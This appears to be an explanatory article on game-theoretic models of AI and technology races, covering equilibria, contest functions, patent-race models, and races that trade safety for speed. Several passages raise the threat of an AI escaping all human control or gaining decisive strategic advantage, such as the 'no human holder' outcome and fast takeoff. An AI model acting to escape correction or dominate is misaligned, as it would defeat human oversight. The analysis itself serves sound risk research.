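# Technology races and whether any equilibrium rules out a dominant superhuman technology

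## Races, leads and what an equilibrium can rule out

A technology race is a contest in which rivals spend resources to reach a technology first, and being first is worth more than being second. Economists have modelled such races between firms chasing a patent, and political scientists between states building weapons. More recently, both have studied races for superhuman technology, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically and militarily important work. Much of this writing uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all such tasks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race would result from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will hold an overwhelming and enduring advantage over its rivals.

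Whether that expectation is right depends partly on engineering and partly on how the rivals behave. Followers can copy a leader, frightened competitors can stop racing, and weaker states can band together or attack. The question is then whether the rivals' incentives prevent a dominant technology from emerging, even if engineers could build one.

### Four outcomes

A technology can be "dominant" because one holder, a state or a company, uses it to dominate all its rivals, or because it escapes every human holder, so that nobody can correct it or switch it off. A force that prevents one kind of dominance may not prevent the other. Ten states with equally strong systems might keep each other in check, for example, while each could still lose control of its own. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, makes the converse point in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*: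 an AI might be able to wreck or destabilize civilization without being able to reliably rearrange the geopolitical order in one side's favour.

A race can therefore end in four ways:

- **Not built.** The rivals stop, or never get there.
- **Built and contested among several holders.** More than one competitor has the technology, or enough of a counterweight to it, and none can dictate to the rest.
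- **Built with one dominant holder.** One competitor can impose its will on the others.
- **Built with no human holder in control.** It no longer matters much who was ahead.

Getting there first is not enough for the third outcome. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence at a cost that compares well with other ways of getting them, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. It also treats the period when only one state has AGI as a phase that may be followed by one in which both do.

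### What an equilibrium is

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each competitor, in which no competitor can gain by changing only their own strategy. If everyone in a country drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Some Nash equilibria depend on bluffs. Suppose a small state threatens to default on all its debts if its neighbour tests a new weapon, and the neighbour believes it and holds off. Neither state gains by changing its strategy alone, because the small state never has to carry out its threat. But if the neighbour did run the test, defaulting would only hurt the small state further. This equilibrium is therefore not subgame-perfect, which would require its threats and promises to be worth carrying out at every later point.

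Models that unfold over time also need a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a breakthrough has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year that begins without it, the hazard rate is 10 percent a year. The chance of no breakthrough after five years is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent.

The last piece is a contest function, a formula that turns the competitors' efforts into their chances of winning or their shares of the prize. A lottery is the simplest example: someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 percent chance. In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, examined closely, competitor *i* puts in effort *C* and gets

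$$p_i = \frac{C_i^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m + \dots + C_N^m}$$

The exponent *m* sets how strongly the contest rewards the bigger effort. If one side spends 200 and the other 100, the bigger spender gets about 59 percent when *m* = 0.5, two thirds when *m* = 1, and eight ninths when *m* = 3. As *m* grows without limit, the formula approaches an auction in which the higher bidder takes everything.

One can read *p* as the probability of taking the whole prize or as a share of a prize that the competitors divide. The algebra is the same, but the difference matters greatly for a superhuman technology. The probability reading can describe a race for sole dominance, while the share reading describes a contested outcome, so a modeller's choice of reading partly answers whether an equilibrium can rule out dominance.

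Whether both sides can spend nothing in equilibrium also depends on the formula. Hirshleifer showed that they can't under the ratio form, because they would split the prize evenly and either could raise its share from 50 to 100 percent by spending a penny. He then tried a formula in which success depends on the *difference* between what the two sides spend, so a side that spends nothing still gets part of the prize. Under this formula, spending a penny barely raises a side's share. With a prize worth 100 and the weight he chose for differences in spending, both sides spend nothing and each gets 50.

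One side can also give up under this formula. When Hirshleifer made the prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that valued it more spent about 66 and took 93 percent, while the other spent nothing and got 7 percent. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited a world with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, later derived both forms from axioms, so neither is simply a mistake.

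### Some equilibria and every equilibrium

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, models a very simple AI race between two countries. They choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology afterwards. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger. Each country has an even chance of being first if they choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*.

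Abraham and colleagues keep the letters. Putting in *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 3 gives these expected payoffs, with country 1's first in each pair:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose both countries choose baseline. A country that then accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, and since being first is worth 8 more than being second, it gains 2. But it also creates a danger that lowers its payoff by 3, so neither country accelerates. If both are already accelerating, the danger remains even if one slows down, and the one that slows down loses 2, so neither does. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and this holds whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is smaller than *c*. If the danger lowered a country's payoff by only 1, each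 country would do better by accelerating whatever the other did, and mutual acceleration would be the only equilibrium, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title.

Both equilibria in this game have a winner, because under its rules one country always develops AGI. The cautious choice is a slower race. We can model a real pause by keeping the four pairs of payoffs and changing the outcomes they represent. If both countries pause, nobody builds the technology, and each keeps its present position, worth 6. If either races, somebody builds it, and whoever does so first dominates the other. The countries' incentives are unchanged, so both pausing and both racing are still equilibria, but pausing now leaves the technology unbuilt, while racing leads to a dominant holder (or perhaps no holder, if the danger comes true).

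This game has an equilibrium without a winner, but it also has at least one with a winner. A set of assumptions rules out an outcome only if the outcome occurs in no equilibrium under those assumptions. People who argue that rivalry will prevent domination often show something like "some equilibrium has no winner" and then rely on the stronger claim that no equilibrium has a winner.

The gap between the two claims matters because the equilibrium in which both countries pause can be fragile. A country that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or pause expects 4 from racing and 3.5 from pausing, so it races, even though both countries would prefer a mutual pause. Pausing has the higher expected payoff only if the country thinks the chance of its rival racing is below one third. In a third equilibrium, each country races with probability one third, and the probability that at least one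 of them builds the technology is five ninths.

To get the stronger claim, suppose two racers are more dangerous than one, so that the shared cost is 6 when both countries race and stays at 3 when only one does. Each country now gets 0 if both race. If its rival races, a country gets 1 by pausing and 0 by racing. If its rival pauses, it gets 6 by pausing and 5 by racing. Pausing is best whatever the other country does, so the mutual pause is the only equilibrium and the game does exclude a winner. The only number changed is the cost when both race. Abraham and colleagues hold the cost fixed however many countries accelerate, and they name this among the assumptions worth relaxing.

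They also let the countries choose again each round, with a constant hazard rate for AGI's arrival and some smaller return on AI investment in the meantime. Mutual caution can then be an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose danger lowers payoffs by 1 and each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. At a hazard rate of 10 percent a round, mutual caution is an equilibrium if its interim return exceeds a lone accelerator's by more than about 0.11 a round. At 50 percent the margin has to exceed 1, so caution is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive sooner.

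Countries that can react to each other may also threaten to accelerate forever after any breach. That threat is subgame perfect as long as accelerating is the best reply to a rival who accelerates, which Abraham and colleagues assume.

### Three kinds of lead

"Winner" can mean several things. In the mildest sense, it means a market leader, with the best product or the largest share of sales, and a competitor may take that lead next year.

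In another RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) defines a stronger concept, in which a leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in the time that matters. Sytsma's formal model covers the capacity for dominance that comes from unequal resources, but not the intention to use that capacity or the possibility of losing control of the AI.

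A decisive strategic advantage is stronger still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead, in technology and whatever else counts, large enough to give its holder "complete world domination".

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which is a hard case for all three. The monopoly was total market leadership, but it wasn't a decisive economic advantage, because owning the bomb set off no feedback that enlarged the American economy at Soviet expense, and the Soviet Union closed the gap in four years.

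People disagree about whether a technological lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of a reading group KatjaGrace led on Bostrom's book, one commenter proposed that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and quickly building more. Another doubted it, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, that the bombers would have had to reach their targets, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

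In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, the first systematic attempt to estimate whether an atomic attack would decide a war with the Soviet Union. The *Harmon Report*, as it became known, estimated that the opening offensive would cause up to 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties in 70 target cities with 28 million people, but concluded that it would not by itself bring about capitulation. The American atomic monopoly had not secured much Soviet obedience in peacetime either. The Berlin blockade and the Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* lists among the shocks of Truman's presidency, both came before the first Soviet bomb.

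This evidence is good but not conclusive. The committee estimated the effect of an initial air offensive, and acknowledged that follow-up attacks could add to the industrial damage. Perhaps a longer monopoly with a larger stockpile would have been decisive. If so, the actual lead still didn't meet Bostrom's definition, because it ended before its holder could use it to achieve domination.

A competitor that has an advantage may be unwilling to use it. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports that some senior American officers wanted a preventive war, but that it never went beyond a strategy exercise. Pimpale would count an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly use it. Bostrom separates having the advantage from using it, which is better for studying equilibria, because willingness follows from the competitors' payoffs and a definition that includes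 it assumes part of the answer. Willingness also depends on who holds the advantage. People dislike staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that restrain people would not restrain an artificial system. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about a technology that no human controls.

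### The objection that most technologies are not races

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten from before the release of GPT-5, opens with roughly the question of who won the electricity race. Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception because they are binary. A country without stealth bombers can still use slightly worse bombers, but there is no slightly worse version of an atomic bomb. In this respect AI looks more like the bomber, since a two-year delay means having a somewhat weaker model.

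According to the essay, racing would make sense only in a fast takeoff, where an AI past some threshold improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes unbridgeable overnight. But nobody would have time to check and correct such a system between improvements, so its makers would probably lose control of it. If that is right, the third outcome, in which one human holder has no rivals, is very unlikely, because the technology would spread to several competing holders unless there were a threshold, in which case no human would control it.

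That is a serious argument against a dominant holder, though it rests on claims about engineering and hardly at all on what rivals choose. Both halves are open to dispute. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, rejects the comparison with stealth. He writes that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Sytsma's objection is more interesting because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The companion post to Sytsma's report concedes that history's commanding leads, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, have always eroded. But a follower whose models catch up may still fall behind in income if the leader has deployed its own models more widely and spent the proceeds on more hardware.

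Rivals can race for a decisive advantage that none of them can get, as long as they believe it is attainable. Mateusz doubts that any state could get such an advantage from AI under present conditions, and suggests that two great powers racing for it anyway may end up in something like the nuclear standoff, each better armed than before but neither able to dictate to the other.

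## One-shot races for a fixed prize

In the simplest formal models of a race, each competitor decides once how hard to try, chance determines the winner, and the winner collects a prize whose size the modeller set in advance. These models omit nearly everything that happens during the race. Economists built the first of them around 1980 to find out whether many firms invent faster than a few. Later writers changed the prize from a patent to superhuman AI and added the risk of a disaster.

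### Buying a chance of discovery

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays a sum at the start for a hazard rate of discovery, and a larger sum buys a higher rate. The first firm to make the discovery takes the whole prize, and the others lose what they paid.

Suppose one firm buys a rate of 0.2 a year and another buys 0.1. The rates add up to 0.3, so the expected wait for a discovery is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years. At every moment the stronger firm is twice as likely as the weaker one to succeed next, so it wins with probability two thirds. In general, if firm *i* has the rate *h* and all the rates sum to *H*, the chance that firm *i* has won by time *t* is

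$$\frac{h_i}{H}\left(1 - e^{-Ht}\right)$$

After five years, the stronger firm has a 52 percent chance of having won and the weaker firm a 26 percent chance, with a 22 percent chance that neither has won. The fraction at the front of the formula is Tullock's ratio form with *m* = 1 and hazard rates in place of effort.

With a constant hazard rate, a firm that has searched for four years without success has the same expected wait for the discovery as it had on its first day, so no firm is ever ahead in this race. Models in which firms can see each other's progress give quite different results.

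### More entrants

Adding firms brings the discovery forward, but whether each firm does more research depends on when it pays for it. Suppose firms pay up front for a chance at a prize worth 100 and don't discount the future. A discovery rate of 0.2 costs a firm 12.5, and doubling the rate quadruples the cost. In equilibrium, each firm buys a rate of 0.2 when there are two firms but only 0.12 when there are ten, because extra research raises a firm's chance of winning by less when it has many rivals. The combined rate still triples, from 0.4 to 1.2, because there are five times as many firms.

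In Lee and Wilde (1980), firms pay a running cost until one of them wins. Each firm then tries harder when it has more rivals, because the race will end sooner and a firm that picks a fast pace expects to pay for it over a shorter time. The table compares the two versions, with the running cost set so that two firms again choose 0.2.

| Firms | Paying at the start: rate each | Combined | Paying while racing: rate each | Combined |
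|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 2.84 |

Increasing the number of firms from two to ten cuts the expected wait from two and a half years to ten months if firms pay at the start, and to about four months if they pay as they go. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) groups both models with Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) because all three relate market structure to the speed of research through a single investment choice.

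### Who bothers to enter

Naudé and Dimitri (2020) ask which teams would enter a race for general AI. Their model is an all-pay contest, in which losers also pay for their research. If one team buys *x* units of research and its rival buys *y*, the team succeeds with probability *ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*). Here *a* is the highest chance of success the team's technology allows, and *b* measures how hard the research is. Even a team without rivals can fail, so there may be no winner. Each team maximizes its chance of winning, subject only to the constraint that it does not expect to lose money.

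Say the prize is 100, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 20 for both teams, and a unit of research costs team A 1 and team B 1.25. If the two teams together buy *X* units, each unit brings in an expected 80/(20 + *X*). That covers A's costs until *X* reaches 60, but B's only until *X* reaches 44. So A buys 60 units and B stays out. A builds the technology with probability 60 percent, and otherwise nobody does. With more teams, only those tied for the highest break-even point can enter. Naudé and Dimitri infer that the number of teams in such a race is unlikely to be very large.

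This result depends heavily on A spending until its expected profit is zero. If A maximized profit instead, it would buy only 20 units when unopposed, few enough for B to enter the race. In equilibrium, A would then buy 12.8 units and B would buy 31.2, so B would be more likely to win despite being less efficient. Naudé and Dimitri themselves point out that mixed motives can bring weaker teams into the race.

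They also suggest taxing the winner at a rate that rises with the danger of its AI. In the example, a 75 percent tax takes so much of the prize that A's break-even point falls to zero. In the only equilibrium, nobody enters and the technology is not built.

### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can gain ground by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, always wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Going from full safety to none therefore raises a team's score by 1, and a larger *μ* makes capability matter more relative to this gain.

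A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if a rival's AI works, where *η* is the enmity between teams. At *η* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *η* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

What the teams do depends on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any capability, not even their own.** With two teams, cutting safety slightly makes a team's AI that much more dangerous in the half of cases where it wins. It also raises the team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *ηs*. These balance at *s* = *μ*/(2*η*), or *μ*/(*nη*) with *n* teams. (If the formula gives more than 1, teams are fully safe.)
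- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team then chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*η*), again up to 1. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win and would be throwing away a good position, while weak teams gamble.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The best team's safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by *η*, again up to 1. If the two are neck and neck, almost nothing remains of their precautions.

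With *μ* = 2 and *η* = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 0% | 60% |
| Own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In these races, more teams raise the danger, and so, broadly, does more knowledge. *Racing to the precipice* similarly concludes that more teams and enmity can make a disaster more likely, and that more information also raises the risk.

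Neither effect always holds, though. If teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing, an extra team can help, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and so takes less risk. With *μ* = 1 and *η* = 0.1, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 39 to 37.5 percent. Information can also help, because teams sometimes learn that one of them is far ahead, and that team can be careful and still win. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *η* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both.

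### How much a small lead decides

In real research the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model for two states but replace certain victory with a difference-form contest function. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the state wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

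The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* = 1, 73 percent when *m* = 10, and more than 99 percent when *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous. A state won't cut corners on safety if doing so barely improves its chances of winning, and as *m* approaches zero both states choose full safety. States that know nothing about capabilities are never in more danger than states that know only their own. Whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities too depends on *m*. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (*μ* = 1.44, *η* = 0.9), openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Under openness, the danger is greatest in a close race, where a little more luck in the outcome makes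 both states quickly restore their precautions. Much of the danger under secrecy comes from weak states gambling, and more luck does less to stop them.

They look for the same pattern in history. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They argue that secrecy made this race worse, and that openness made the space race worse after the public launch of Sputnik.

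The missile case shows that a false belief about a rival can drive heavy spending. It is weaker evidence for the model's main claim, because the model concerns accidents caused by cutting corners, not the danger of building a thousand missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues also infer *m* from how confident people sounded about progress rather than measuring it directly, which makes the theory hard to refute.

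The extension to losers' tests is more troubling for AI. So far only the winner could cause a disaster, but a state that is about to lose may already be running dangerous systems. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When the states have no knowledge of capabilities, the higher score is certain to win, and *μ* = 2 and *η* = 1, safety falls from 1 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to one half.

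### Whether splitting an industry makes it more reckless

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that a race among ten labs is better than a race between two. In his model, every player ends up with some version of the technology, and versions with looser restrictions are stronger. A catastrophe happens if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold. A player gets 0 for losing, −1 for a catastrophe and *π* for winning, where *π* can differ between players.

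A player who is more cautious than another gives up strength without making anyone safer. So in every pure-strategy equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the player who most wants to win determines which levels are possible. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk igniting the atmosphere. Polborn reads that as *π* = 0. But having one such player among several does not change which levels are possible.

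A cautious equilibrium can survive only if loosening restrictions by 1 percent would lower everyone's chance of survival by at least

$$\frac{(N-1)\,\alpha\,\pi}{N(N+\pi)}$$

percent, where *N* is the number of players, *π* belongs to the keenest of them, and *α* measures how strongly the contest rewards the stronger version. With *α* = 1 and *π* = 0.1, this is 0.024 for two players and 0.016 for five, so caution is easier to sustain with five. In a crowd, a slightly stronger version is less likely to change who wins.

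However, going from two players to three makes caution easier only when *π* is below 1, meaning that even the player keenest to win cares more about avoiding catastrophe. This is the natural assumption if the catastrophe is extinction. If it is something milder, such as mass unemployment, a third player could make things worse. For any *N*, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because one player's caution achieves nothing once the others have dropped theirs. If *α* is high enough, this is the only equilibrium, even when everyone cares far more about surviving than about winning.

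A later paper co-written by Polborn, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total industry resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Suppose the winner gains 10 if AGI goes well, everyone loses 20 if it goes badly, and it goes badly 40 percent of the time. Winning is then worth −2 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival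 is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −8 on average, and joining with an even chance of winning is worth −5.

Whether adding labs increases racing depends on how the total hazard grows with the number of labs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adding labs increases racing when they divide a given total hazard between them, but it can reduce racing when each lab's frontier system carries a fixed hazard. AI companies might be closer to either case, so the claim that mergers would make the race safer needs evidence about the technology as well as a model.

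### A prize that the modeller writes in

All these models fix the winner's prize before the race starts. If the prize for Loury's two firms is cut from 100 to 25, each firm halves its rate to 0.1 and the expected wait doubles to five years, but exactly one firm still wins and takes everything. Because nothing the firms do affects the prize, the models can show how rivals behave if dominance is available, but not whether it is available.

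Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that bargaining over shares of a pie is the wrong way to model such races, and cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. They also say that enmity should be low in a race for a slightly better fighter jet, because the loser gives up little. So anyone using the model has to decide beforehand whether AI is more like a fighter jet or more like world domination, and most of the disagreement is about that question.

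Polborn lets his contest function represent either a player's chance of winning the whole benefit or the player's share of it. Every player makes the same choices in both cases, so his equilibria can't rule out either a single dominant holder or several competing ones.

Believing in the prize is enough to start a race. If rivals expect the winner to dominate the world, they will cut just as many corners whether or not they are right. They can also misjudge each other's chances of success. Einstein later said that had he known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

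The models are more informative about what happens after somebody builds the technology than about whether anybody builds it. If a disaster means losing control of the AI, then *s* divides the probability between a dominant human holder and no human holder, and rivalry clearly changes that split. Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody builds the technology, and Emery-Xu and colleagues name the fixed set of entrants as a limitation, since most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons program.

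The prize can also depend on competition after the race. In Delbono and Lambertini's model, firms race for an innovation and then compete to sell their products, so the value of winning depends on how many rivals are left in the market. As the number of firms grows, total research in their simulations can rise, fall, or rise and then fall. So even the finding that extra entrants bring a discovery forward depends on holding the prize fixed.

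## When a leader pulls away and when a follower catches up

In Loury's model, past research brings a firm no closer to the discovery, so no firm can fall behind. But most real research accumulates, and when rivals can also see each other's progress, a follower has to keep deciding whether competing is still worth the money. Followers may then drop out, leaving a firm with a very small head start as the only competitor.

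### Why followers give up

Suppose two players take turns. On each turn, a player either pays 4 to move one step towards the finish or stays put. The first to finish gets a prize worth 10. Both start two steps away.

We can solve this game by backward induction, which means working out the last decisions first. A player one step from the finish pays 4 to collect 10, so it will finish. A player two steps away whose rival is one step away should therefore not invest, because the rival will finish on the next turn regardless. At the start, the first mover can pay for one step, knowing that its rival will then never invest, and pay for another to finish with a profit of 2.

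The winner spends 8, the same as it would have spent without a rival. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of a race for an indivisible prize often behaves as if it were the only player, and that if the rival affects its behavior at all, it does so only in the first stage.

The player nearest the finish does not always win. Say one player needs three steps and values the prize at 20, while the other needs two steps and values it at 6. The second player would have to spend 8 to get something worth 6, so it never starts, and the player further back wins. In his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, which covers his work with Harris, Vickers (1985) adds that patience and research efficiency matter too. He also finds that a player gains some strategic advantage if it only wants to stop its rival from winning.

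Those races involve no luck, but a follower can also give up when luck matters, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their simplest model, a firm's hazard rate of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. The patent would repay one firm's research, but if two firms both carried on until the discovery, both would expect to lose money. One firm starts slightly earlier. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the later firm does no research at all, however short the head start, even when it would have had a nearly even chance of winning if both had carried on.

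The reasoning again works backwards from a later point in the race. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable as a firm gains experience. At some point a firm has enough experience to continue even against a rival that will never quit, and the leader reaches that point first. The follower would still expect a loss then, so it would quit. Both firms can predict this, so the leader has no reason to quit earlier and the follower has no reason to start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this result ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

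Under these assumptions, no equilibrium has two active rivals, which is the opposite of what someone hoping for a balance would want. But this result holds only if the prize is too small for both firms to profit from racing to the end. Otherwise neither quits, and a prize as large as world domination might easily be enough for both to profit. The result also requires that firms can't commit to continuing. If the later firm could commit to carrying on no matter what, the earlier one would do better to drop out.

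### How a follower gets ahead

Suppose that in the turn-taking game, a player two steps from the end has a probability *q* of finishing in one move. If its rival is one step away, the player has one last try. It must spend 4 for an expected return of 10*q*, so it competes if *q* is above 0.4. At *q* = 0.3 it stays out, even though it would have a 30% chance of winning if it tried.

At *q* = 0.5, both players are in the race from the start. The first mover has a 75 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of 2.5, while the second mover has a 25 percent chance and an expected profit of 0.5.

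The threshold also depends on how much the follower would lose if the rival won. A firm that loses the race usually just gets nothing, but a state may lose its independence. If the follower would lose 30 when the rival wins, trying is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 0.1, because success now gains 10 and avoids a loss of 30. So a follower that fears domination will try at odds that a firm would refuse.

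Fudenberg and colleagues get a similar effect by dividing research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then the patent. Suppose each stage has a hazard rate of 20 percent a year. The first stage costs 8 a year and the second 10, the patent is worth 100, and neither firm discounts the future. A firm alone in the second stage expects to net 50, and if both firms reach it, each expects to net 25.

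Once one firm has made the preliminary invention, the other would be paying 8 a year for a 20 percent chance of something worth 25. The cost exceeds the expected gain, so it quits. Before then, each firm has an equal chance of making the invention first, and expects to make 5 by racing until that happens and quitting if it loses. If neither firm ever quit, each would expect to lose 5. Both firms therefore compete hard until one makes the preliminary invention, and that firm then continues alone.

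In a version where experience helps in the first stage, the firm slightly behind may also stay in, because an early breakthrough would put it ahead and could drive its rival out. For other values of the costs and the prize, it still drops out at the start. A follower keeps racing because it has some prospect of becoming the favourite, and a mere chance of winning may not be enough.

Secrecy can have the same effect as luck. In another model, firms choose their effort each period and see what a rival has done only afterwards. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 10, and two steps in the same period cost 30. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same period, the prize goes to whoever has done more work in total, and if they tie, each has an equal chance of winning it.

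When the follower is one step behind, both sides randomize in equilibrium. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would take only one step, because that is cheaper. The follower could then take two steps and draw level, paying 30 for an even chance of winning 100. If the leader always took two steps to prevent this, the follower would quit, and the leader would be wasting money on the second step. In equilibrium, the leader takes one step with probability 60 percent, and the follower quits with probability 60 percent. The follower draws level 24 percent of the time and wins in half of those cases. On average it breaks even. A follower two or more steps behind always quits.

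If firms learn about each other twice as quickly, the follower gives up at half the gap. As the delay in learning approaches zero, the model approaches ε-preemption. Good intelligence about a rival's laboratory therefore protects the leader, because the follower can profit from a sprint only if it can hide it.

The effect of a bigger prize depends on how close the race is to the finish. Fudenberg and colleagues find that with a bigger prize, a follower who is one step behind will stay in the race even when the finish is further away, and they say that leapfrogging also becomes more likely. At the last step, a bigger prize has the opposite effect. If the prize in the example is 200, the leader has more to lose and guards its position more often. The follower then quits with probability 80 percent, and its chance of drawing level falls to 6 percent.

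Followers don't always quit. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers combined luck with continuous choices of effort, and found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. In an earlier version in Vickers's thesis, the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war. Once one player leads, both slacken markedly but neither stops, and the leader will very probably win.

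### Who wants the next step more

So far the leader and the follower have valued the prize equally. But an incumbent that already sells the best product or holds the strongest position may value it more or less than a challenger does.

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent monopolist has more to gain from winning a patent than an entrant does. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 a year if it patents a new product and keeps its monopoly. If an entrant gets the patent instead, the two firms compete, and the incumbent earns 30 and the entrant 40. Winning the patent is therefore worth 70 a year to the incumbent and only 40 to the entrant, so the incumbent will outbid the entrant. This holds whenever the monopoly profit exceeds the two firms' combined profits under competition, which it usually does because competition lowers prices.

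Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that the conclusion can reverse when the date of discovery is uncertain. Suppose the incumbent earns 60 a year from its old product, and the new product will drive the old one off the market. The winner will earn 100 a year and the loser nothing, so each firm would earn 100 more by winning than by losing. But making the discovery today would raise the incumbent's income by only 40, because it would lose the 60 it already earns, while the entrant's income would rise by the full 100. The entrant therefore has more reason to hurry and spends more on research.

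Vickers reported that Gilbert and Newbery replied that the difference came from assumptions about who moves first, not from uncertainty. He concluded that no assumption about the order of moves is entirely satisfactory when firms choose their research once and for all.

How much each argument matters depends on how close the rivals are. An incumbent that expects a rival to succeed within months can't protect its present income by going slowly, so Reinganum's reason for delay nearly disappears. That reason is strongest when no rival is close. A leader that is far ahead may therefore move slowly until a follower gets near, and then defend its position very hard.

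Several incumbents are worse than one at keeping newcomers out, because each would like another to pay for doing so. Vickers found that a joint venture can solve this problem, but that incumbents have an incentive to form one to deter entry only if the patented technology doesn't greatly reduce costs. If that carries over to AI, a group of established companies or allied states would find it hardest to act together against an entrant when the new technology is a large advance.

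### Races that follow one another

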